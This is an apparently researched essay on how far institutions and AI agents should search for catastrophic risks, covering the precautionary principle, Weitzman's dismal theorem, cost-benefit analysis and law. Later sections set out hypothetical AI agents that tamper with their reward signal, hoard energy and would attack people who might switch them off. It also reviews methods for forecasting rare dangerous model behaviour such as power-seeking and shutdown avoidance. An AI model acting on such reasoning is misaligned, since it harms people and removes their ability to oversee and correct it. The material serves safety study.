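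Turner and Hartzell describe a difficulty with this reply. Manson's objection returns if the test is too easy, but if it is too strict, the principle stops applying when scientific evidence is missing, which is when its supporters most want to use it. The difficulty is worse for searches, because people often search to find out whether a threat is plausible. In 2019 few biologists would have called mirror bacteria a plausible danger, so a funder that required plausibility before paying for research might never have paid Kevin Esvelt to investigate them.

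Alan Randall's version reduces this problem by making the required evidence depend on the remedy. A government needs less evidence to act when the threat is more serious or when acting is likely to reveal more about it. Slight evidence can therefore justify a cheap search, though a ban needs a stronger case. This resembles value-of-information reasoning, but Randall does not require exact probabilities.

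Daniel Steel answers Manson by requiring the precautionary principle to be consistent, meaning that a version of it must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Suppose one vague theory suggests that a new pesticide could be disastrous, and another equally vague theory suggests the same about banning it. A rule that accepts vague theories as evidence forbids both choices and so fails Steel's test. The regulator must then raise the standard of evidence until the rule no longer forbids both. Steel also requires the regulator to choose the cheapest of the precautions that the rule consistently recommends.

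Even a consistent version of the precautionary principle may be too demanding. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves results suggesting that two plausible versions are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Yet people make such trade-offs with their own lives all the time, as when they cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill (Stefánsson, *Catastrophic Risk*).

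He also describes how expected utility allows the same kind of trade-off for humanity as a whole. Some chance of human extinction must be small enough to accept in return for a 0.1 per cent increase in world GDP. A one-year increase of that size would be worth roughly $110 billion. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1.6 million, as in the earlier calculation about mirror bacteria, the highest acceptable chance would be about 1 in 116,000. Most people would probably think this far too high, but they could object to the value placed on human survival without objecting to every trade-off.

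### How much investigation is enough

The philosopher Christian Munthe applies the precautionary principle to the question of when to stop investigating. Decision-makers nearly always lack some relevant facts, and they must choose between acting anyway and spending resources to learn more. For ordinary risks, institutions can stop at a conventional point. A drug regulator, for example, can require a certain kind of evidence and then decide, even though it would always learn something from further trials.

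Munthe thinks this solution fails for existential risks. The possible harm is so great that one more study always seems worth its cost, so each risk seems to justify spending every available resource on it. He calls this the "black hole challenge". Steel's requirement to use the cheapest precaution doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't determine how much safety to aim for.

One of Munthe's answers is to look for an option that is good enough. Suppose the choices range from using a new technology at once, through increasing amounts of study, to never using it. If a moderate amount of study is good enough, doing less is irresponsible and doing more becomes increasingly hard to justify. But if "good enough" depends on what is at stake, the threat of extinction makes anything short of total effort look inadequate. He needs a standard that does not rise with the stakes, and he admits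 he does not have one.

His other answer, which he slightly prefers, relies on psychology. People are reluctant to start a project with no end in sight, and reluctant to end a large project once they have started it. Setting an end point in advance helps with both problems, even if the choice of point is partly arbitrary. The target of finding 90 per cent of large asteroids served this purpose.

Munthe's black hole challenge is less serious when searching has diminishing returns. In the earlier search model, a loss a thousand times larger justified a budget only four times larger, provided the agency knew how effective its search was. The challenge is serious mainly when the stakes have no limit or when nobody can tell how much of the danger a search would find.

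### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends a simpler rule: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI already causes harm. Price thinks people should study both kinds of risk.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected to delaying the launch, and managers at the booster supplier overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle program's 135 missions ended in disaster,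 so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

For AI, Price suggests a standard based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI system that could kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance still means 800 expected deaths. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 is 0.38 per cent, which is 38,000 times Price's limit.

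Price also argues that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. Emergency doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients because missing a real case could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Since wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be the worst mistake of all, he thinks dismissing one requires a very strong case.

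He accepts that, taken too far, his rule could forbid almost anything, as in Pascal's mugging. He replies that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are not tiny. This is a good answer for AI, but it leaves open what to do when a qualified expert warns of a truly remote danger. His argument about the burden of proof is also stronger for funding studies than for imposing bans, because a mistaken study wastes a little money while a mistaken ban could cause many deaths. "Taking a risk seriously" should therefore usually begin with a search.

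### The dismal theorem

Economists studying climate change face a similar problem. Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem" shows that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no limit.

1. Scientists don't know exactly how the climate will respond to greenhouse gases. They are also unsure how far the truth could lie from their best estimate, because they have little evidence about extreme warming.
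2. Allowing for this further doubt gives the probabilities a "fat tail". Under a bell curve, the probability falls extremely quickly as outcomes get worse. With a fat tail, it falls much more slowly.
3. Losing a given amount of consumption matters more to people who have less. Economists often represent this with a utility formula such as −1/C, where C is consumption. As C approaches zero, utility falls without limit.
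4. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, each worse outcome eventually adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total is infinite.

The illustration below measures catastrophes by how many times they halve the world's consumption. Under the formula −1/C, one halving reduces utility by 1 unit, two by 3, three by 7, and n by 2ⁿ − 1. Both columns of probabilities start with a 10 per cent chance of exactly one halving. In the thin-tailed column, each further halving is a tenth as likely. In the fat-tailed column, the chance of n halvings is 1/(10n³).

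| Halvings | Loss | Chance, thin tail | Added to expected loss | Chance, fat tail | Added to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 100 | 0.03 | 1 in 80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 in 10²⁰ | Almost nothing | 1 in 80,000 | 13 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10³⁰ | Almost nothing | 1 in 270,000 | About 4,000 |

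The expected loss adds up to about 0.14 with the thin tail but grows without limit with the fat tail. Taken literally, Weitzman's result implies that society should give up almost everything it has now to secure slightly more consumption in the future.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition unreasonable because it implies that people would pay almost any amount to remove an infinitesimal chance of zero consumption. The same reasoning would apply to asteroids, strangelets and many other remote dangers, and society cannot give up almost everything for each of them. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the evidence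 got worse.

The infinite result is the easiest part to reject. Halving consumption twenty times would leave each person with about a millionth of what they consume today, and everyone would have starved long before then. Stefánsson cites the philosopher John Broome, who doubts that a catastrophe can be bad without limit because we are "a finite species living on a finite planet".

But Weitzman could accept a limit on losses and still have a strong argument, because the expected loss under a fat tail depends on where the limit is. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is about 1 if no loss can be worse than ten halvings, and about 157 if the limit is twenty. With the thin tail, it is about 0.14 either way. The theorem's practical lesson is that analysts can't safely ignore the worst outcomes, and that research into how likely they are could be very valuable if it leads governments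 to act differently. It does not show that society should spend everything on preventing a climate catastrophe.

### What cost-benefit analysis supports

Cost-benefit analysis resembles expected utility, but it measures outcomes by what people would pay for them. US agencies have had to use it for major regulations since 1981, and a White House office reviews the results. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes a major weakness in this system, which is that the standard techniques work when analysts can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence, and they often can't do that for a catastrophe.

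Break-even analysis sometimes avoids this problem. Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worthwhile even though nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall. The method fails if the possible benefits and harms both range from nothing to something enormous. Agencies can also postpone a decision while they gather data, as federal guidance from 2003 suggested, although the guidance warned that delay and research have costs too.

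Shulman and Thornley, whose $400 billion package against catastrophes passed a standard cost-benefit test, begin with published estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe in the next century: 10 per cent from AI, 5 per cent from nuclear war and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if it stays constant. They assume the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, only about a twentieth of the risk per decade. If the true risk were ten times lower, the package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same reduction, which is much less plausible.

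The result also depends on how lives are valued. If each healthy year of life is worth $100,000, the benefit falls from $646 billion to about $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley's case for preparing against pandemics is firmer because it is based on a disaster that has happened. Economists estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Such pandemics happen about once a century, so cutting the risk by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points a year, would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Their proposed pandemic measures, including an observatory to look for new pathogens in wastewater, would cost less than that. A search can therefore pay for itself by reducing the risk of ordinary pandemics, even if it never finds anything that threatens humanity.

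National governments usually give most weight to their own citizens. Suppose the ministry serves 80 million people. A one in a million chance that the pathogen kills everyone then amounts to 80 expected deaths among them, so the clinics, which save 500, are the better choice. Even if the search always worked, it would save more people than the clinics only in a country of over 500 million. Shulman and Thornley therefore want countries to share costs. On their cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion programme that reduced the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

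Cost-benefit analysis also limits spending on people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund refuges that would help humanity rebuild after a disaster, but only up to the amount today's citizens are willing to pay.

### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that doing every project to prevent a catastrophe may be a mistake, even if each one passes a cost-benefit test. Large projects make society poorer, which changes what the next project is worth.

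Suppose there are three unrelated threats. Society would permanently give up at most 20 per cent of its consumption to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 18 per cent of whatever consumption is left. Considered alone, each project passes. If w is the most that society would give up to remove one threat, then under the utility formula −1/C the most it would give up to remove k such threats is

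1 − 1/(1 + kw/(1 − w)).

| Threats removed | Most that society would give up | Actual cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 18% | Better than doing nothing |
| Two | 33.3% | 32.8% | Better than doing nothing, but worse than removing one |
| Three | 42.9% | 44.9% | Worse than doing nothing |

All three projects looked worthwhile, but society should remove only one of the threats. Separate agencies could each do a correct analysis and together leave everyone worse off.

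The effect is large here because each project takes almost a fifth of all consumption, but it nearly disappears for cheap projects. NASA's planetary defence programme costs about $250 million a year, which is too little to affect what Americans can spend on pandemics. Martin and Pindyck's result is therefore a reason to assess expensive remedies together, but agencies can usually assess searches separately unless the searches compete for the same small budget.

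### The three approaches compared

| | Expected utility | Precautionary principle | Cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | An act has higher expected utility than the alternatives | A threat is serious and plausible, even without proof | Expected benefits exceed costs in money |
| Role of probability | Weights every outcome, however unlikely | Little or none in most versions, beyond a test of plausibility | Weights outcomes, though analysts may omit those they can't quantify |
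| Duty to search | Whenever the information is worth more than it costs | Falls on whoever proposes a risky activity, and often on nobody if the threat is natural | Only if someone proposes the search as a project and it passes the test |
| Burden of proof | On neither side | On the proponent of the activity in strong versions | Usually on whoever wants to regulate or spend |
| What limits spending | Better uses of the money, but nothing if the stakes are unlimited | Proportionality, in versions that require it | What citizens would pay to reduce their own risks |

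### What laws require

The European Union's treaties make the precautionary principle a basis of its environmental policy. In practice, the EU combines it with much of the reasoning in cost-benefit analysis. Under the European Commission's guidance from 2000, officials should keep precautions proportionate, examine the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review their measures as the science develops.

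European courts also test whether a risk is plausible. Pfizer challenged a ban on an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. The EU had imposed the ban because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, even though its own scientific advisers thought the evidence too weak. In 2002 the court upheld the ban but ruled that governments cannot base precautions on a purely hypothetical risk.

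The EU makes companies responsible for searching for hazards in chemicals. Under a 2006 regulation called REACH, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical in a year must register it and supply safety data. Without the data, the company cannot legally sell the chemical.

The United States has a law aimed at catastrophes in general. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years and to repeat the assessment every ten years. The department must also plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe and test the plan in an exercise.

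The research organisation RAND published the first assessment in 2024, covering asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, largely because of human activity. The Act requires the government to assess these risks regularly, but it sets no target for reducing them and does not require anyone to search for a particular threat. Congress went further in the 2005 law on asteroids and told NASA what to find and by when.

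Laws on AI mostly require developers to do the searching. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code published in July 2025, developers should always examine four risks and look for others. The four are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The Act gave the European Commission the power to fine these developers from August 2026.

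American policy has moved away from requiring proof of safety. In 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest AI models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

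He signed a milder law in September 2025, which took effect the following January. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, follow their published plans and report serious incidents. They don't have to show a model is safe before releasing it. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the largest fine for a violation is $1 million.

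## What an artificial agent that can never be certain would do

A public body stops searching when its money runs out, its deadline passes or its voters lose patience. An artificial agent might have none of these limits. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a very capable AI system whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The agent can never be certain that it has achieved even this modest, seemingly safe goal, because it might have miscounted or its memory of making the paperclips might be false. Bostrom argues that it could always expect to do slightly better by checking again than by stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, an online guide to one chapter of the book, calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into equipment for its goal at humanity's expense.

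### The value of one more check

Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and the agent thinks it has a one in a billion chance of having failed. Another check would find most of the remaining errors and let the agent correct them, which would cut the chance of failure to one in 10 billion. The gain is

1/1,000,000,000 − 1/10,000,000,000 = 9 × 10^-10

of the goal's full value. If checking costs the agent nothing, it is better than stopping. The next check gains a tenth as much, but that is still more than zero, and so is the gain from every check after it.

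This differs from Pascal's mugging because the stakes are small. All the future checks together are worth at most a billionth of the goal's value. Bounding the agent's utility wouldn't help, because it already has a ceiling of 1. A rule that ignored probabilities below one in a million would make the agent stop checking, but such rules have the faults described earlier.

### From checking to removing threats

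In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn numerical rewards. Their article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

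The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so either could determine its reward. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so it learns that its reward depends only on what the camera sees. From then on it tries to make the camera see a 1 forever, whatever happens to the rest of the world.

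Asteroids, cosmic rays or people could damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce these risks. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. If it were advanced enough to win, it would leave people too little energy to survive.

Governments have better uses for most of their money than removing the remaining 1 in 100,000 chance of a large asteroid impact in the next century. But if such an impact would destroy the camera, the agent would keep spending to remove even that risk, then turn to comets and to dangers nobody has identified.

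The agent would probably deal with the threat from people first. If the chance that someone will switch off the camera is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance over a century is nearly 10 per cent, almost 10,000 times the risk from asteroids. An agent that cared only about the next century would gain by attacking humanity if it thought its chance of losing was below about 10 per cent. A weaker agent would do better to leave people alone.

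### The assumptions behind the argument

Michael Cohen sets out the paper's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about how its surroundings work.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal (what the camera sees) and not what the signal represents (the number on the box).
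4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win.

Cohen then estimates humanity's chance of survival, using figures he considers optimistic. He assigns 20 per cent to laws that governments successfully enforce, 28 per cent to a single group stopping everyone else, 3 per cent to nobody building such agents carelessly and 10 per cent to at least one assumption failing in every dangerous agent. These add up to 61 per cent, leaving a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and most concern politics more than the behaviour of agents.

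Critics object that an agent trained with rewards won't necessarily want rewards. People learn partly through dopamine, a chemical in the brain, but most of them don't try to maximise it. Cohen replies that people are a poor guide to an agent that learns only from rewards, because people also have innate desires. He adds that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what produces reward to do well. This reply is good for agents that keep learning while they work, but weaker for a system that stops learning after training. Cohen accepts that such a system could not run the experiment with the paper.

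The argument also assumes that the agent has no other use for its resources and loses nothing by making further effort. Someone who has locked the front door could always go back and check it again, but has other things to do. Suppose the paperclip agent also cared about humanity's survival, but only a millionth as much as about its paperclips. If its paperclip goal has a value of 1, destroying humanity to run more checks would lose it 10^-6 and gain it at most 10^-9, so it would leave people alone.

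The agent with the camera would need to care far more about people. If they had a 10 per cent chance of switching off its camera, it would prefer to leave them alone only if it valued their survival at about a tenth of a century's reward or more. A slight concern for people could therefore prevent pointless checking, but it would still not be safe for people to threaten the agent's reward.

### Making the agent stop

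The simplest change is to penalize the agent for each action. If the penalty for a check is 10^-12 of the goal's value, the agent runs three more checks and stops.

| Further check | Chance of failure afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 10 billion | 9 × 10^-10 |
| Second | 1 in 100 billion | 9 × 10^-11 |
| Third | 1 in 1 trillion | 9 × 10^-12 |
| Fourth | 1 in 10 trillion | 9 × 10^-13 |

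If each check used a thousandth of the resources, the agent would run only three more checks. The number of checks grows slowly, like the search budget in the earlier model.

The penalty for using energy has to be high enough to protect what people care about. The world uses roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year. If the agent loses 10^-30 of its goal's value for each joule it uses, using a whole year's supply would lose it 6 × 10^-10, so it would do that for a single check that gains 9 × 10^-10. A penalty ten times higher would prevent this, but a very high penalty would also discourage useful work. An energy penalty also doesn't prevent harmful acts that use little energy.

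A time limit is another option. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk, but it could still spend forever checking that the milk had arrived. A fixed deadline avoids this problem, because nothing the agent does after the deadline can affect whether it succeeds. However, an agent whose goal is to make a million paperclips by midnight still has a reason to use everything it can reach until then.

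An agent with a short horizon also has less reason to experiment with its reward, because an experiment takes up more of the time it cares about. Cohen has proposed combining a short horizon with a sealed room that holds the agent and its human operator until the task ends. But such agents cannot plan over the long term, which many developers will want them to do. Cohen expects few developers to accept physical containment unless regulators require it.

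The agent could instead choose any act that is good enough, an approach called satisficing. An agent that needs to be only 95 per cent sure of success can stop when it reaches that level, but it can also keep checking forever, because that meets the standard too. A satisficer might even build a utility-maximiser to do the job. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer to avoid this. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share, q, of the distribution.

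No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that a person in the agent's position would seize the power grid to recount paperclips. A utility-maximiser would certainly do it if that action had the highest expected utility. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent of actions would do it at most one time in 10 million.

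This protection can disappear when the agent makes a series of choices. If a harmful plan takes five steps and the agent quantilizes at each one, the plan can be up to 100⁵, or 10 billion, times as likely as under the base distribution. Even if a person would follow the plan only one time in a billion, that limit would allow the agent to follow it every time. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

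Quantilizers also give up performance, because they rarely choose an excellent action that a person would almost never take. *When to use quantilization* adds that the guarantee applies when the effects missing from the utility function can only be harmful. If those effects could also be very good, the hidden benefits of some ordinary actions may offset the harm done by others, and a quantilizer might drop the beneficial actions. In that case, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

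*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) suggests another simple change, multiplying the utility of each act by the probability that people would not judge it catastrophic. If the paperclip agent thought there was even a one in a million chance that people would judge its next check catastrophic, checking would lose about 10^-6 in expected utility and gain only 9 × 10^-10. The agent would stop checking, provided it predicted people's judgement correctly.

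### Whether most goals lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom thinks the danger extends well beyond paperclips. In his thesis of instrumental convergence, he argues that survival, resources and better technology would help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would probably pursue them. Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random. Given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options, or a series of choices, he finds that the agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that lead to more choices later and, in many cases, acts that preserve its present desires.

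A bias against leaving things to chance sounds like a reason to keep checking. But when Gallow assumes that the random desires follow a bell curve, the bias depends on

√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of an act's possible outcomes. The result is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. For the paperclip agent, another check raises it from about 0.999999999 to 0.9999999999, so the bias towards checking is negligible.

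The preference for more choices is not a drive to survive either. Gallow describes an agent that can either stay safe and end the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. He also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one.

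These results weaken the claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to build a fortress around a camera. They are less reassuring about the agents people will build, because developers don't choose goals at random. Developers train agents to achieve results, and money, energy and computing power help with many of those. Gallow's random desires can also be about the acts themselves, so an agent might prefer calculating digits of π to stopping to gather resources, whatever the resources would let it do later.

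Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In a 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent that can move resources between regions of the universe takes the resources from any region it doesn't care about if they are useful elsewhere. Thorstad replies that designers decide how much the agent cares about the region where people live, and that the theorem gives no reason to think they would make it care too little.

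He also objects to treating an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand or respond to the reasons against it. His criticism of the theorem is convincing. But an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it, and designers may fail to give it the concerns they intend. Experiments are needed to find out how often they fail.

### How language models choose

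Thorstad also questions whether trained systems pursue goals the way a utility-maximiser does. The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest utility, as estimated by the researchers, more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models did this more often than smaller ones.

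Such estimates may make a model's preferences look more consistent than they are. Stober (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that pooling a model's answers to moral dilemmas produced a consistent ranking that matched none of its individual sets of choices. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that describing a choice differently can change how much risk a model accepts, as it does with people. A utility-maximiser would make the same choice under any description of the same outcomes.

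Some models come close to maximising expected winnings on ordinary bets. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the gamble over a sure payment 99 per cent of the time when the gamble was worth more on average, and 3 per cent of the time when it was worth less. The older GPT-4o mini took 83 per cent of the better gambles and 54 per cent of the worse ones.

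Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, which combines tiny probabilities with vast prizes. They asked each model the most it would pay to play, 10 times at the minimum randomness setting and 30 times at a higher one. The median offer was $20 at the lower setting and $10 at the higher one. Maximising expected winnings would require an infinite offer, which only two or three models gave.

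The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its average payout to $21. At the higher setting, 26 of the 28 models offered about $21. Since at least half of the models had offered $10 or less for the original game, at least 12 offered more for the shorter version, even though it can never pay more than the original. No utility-maximiser that prefers more money to less would do that. The models seem to have calculated the average when it was finite and given a conventional small number when it was infinite.

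The models were also less cautious when the researchers told them they had $100 or $10,000, and 13 of the 28 offered nearly all of it. A player who pays $10,000 for the original game has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of winning it back. Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompts did not change 65 per cent of the models' response patterns.

The dollars in the St. Petersburg experiment were imaginary, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. Turning it off may have affected the results, because *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that reasoning models and conversational ones differed in their risky choices. The newest models in the St. Petersburg experiment date from April 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones.

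A model can also estimate a small probability well and then bet as if it were much smaller. In *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, the blogger kosti offered models a choice between two bets, varied the payout of one and inferred from their choices what probability they were acting on. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 acted as if the chance of winning were about 1 in 10,000, far below the true figure, and most of the models kept to very safe strategies. When kosti asked them for the probability directly, they all estimated it closely. This was an informal test with small stakes. If the same gap exists for catastrophes, asking a model how likely a disaster is would not reveal how much it would spend looking for one.

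## Testing AI systems for rare and dangerous behaviour

Before releasing a model, an AI company has to choose how much to spend looking for dangerous behaviour that may not exist. A model that misbehaves once in 10 million uses has a 99 per cent chance of passing all of 100,000 tests, but at a billion uses a day it will misbehave about 100 times daily. By the rule of three, 100,000 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day.

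*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A developer would need about 30 million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure at least once, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from far fewer tests.

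### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply today may get a harmful one tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to get more information out of a small test. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred prompts like those the model will receive after release.
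2. Estimate each prompt's chance of producing the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet.
3. Take the ten riskiest prompts and fit a line that relates this chance to how rare such risky prompts are.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. If Q(n) is the chance of bad behaviour for the riskiest prompt in n, the method assumes that

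−ln Q(n) = c / nᵏ,

where c and k are constants that the test reveals. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then shrinks −ln Q by the same factor. In this invented example, a test of 1,000 prompts supplies the first two rows and the formula supplies the others.

| Number of prompts | −ln Q | Chance of bad behaviour for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
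| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all the sizes they tried. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts did so 72 per cent of the time.

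Most of these forecasts estimated the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled many replies to each prompt and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the riskiest prompt would elicit that information in more than half of its replies.

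They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points when no instructions in the small test had made the model prefer the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

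The largest deployments in the study were about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending a line fitted to ten points a thousand times further than that. The method also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after release, but malicious users adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

### Searching where failures are likely

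Importance sampling is a different approach, in which testers deliberately choose inputs likely to cause a failure and then correct for having done so. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a certain phrase, and the model fails on a tenth of those prompts. The true failure rate is one in 10 million. A tester could instead draw 1,000 prompts, half of which contain the phrase, and see about 50 failures. The phrase is 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts for only 1/500,000:

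50 / 1,000 × 1/500,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The tester gets the right answer from 1,000 prompts instead of tens of millions, but only because they know about the phrase and how common it is.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random text would make a model output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of input. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in plain sampling.

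Besides importance sampling, the researchers tested methods that use the model's internal activity. The best method records this activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. The 65,536 records yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

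Wu and Hilton remained interested in the internal methods because importance sampling works only if the search finds an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but you can estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. Their experiments were far from the failures people fear, since they used random strings of tokens as inputs and outputs one token long. A developer could filter out a single dangerous token, but a harmful plan might take thousands of tokens.

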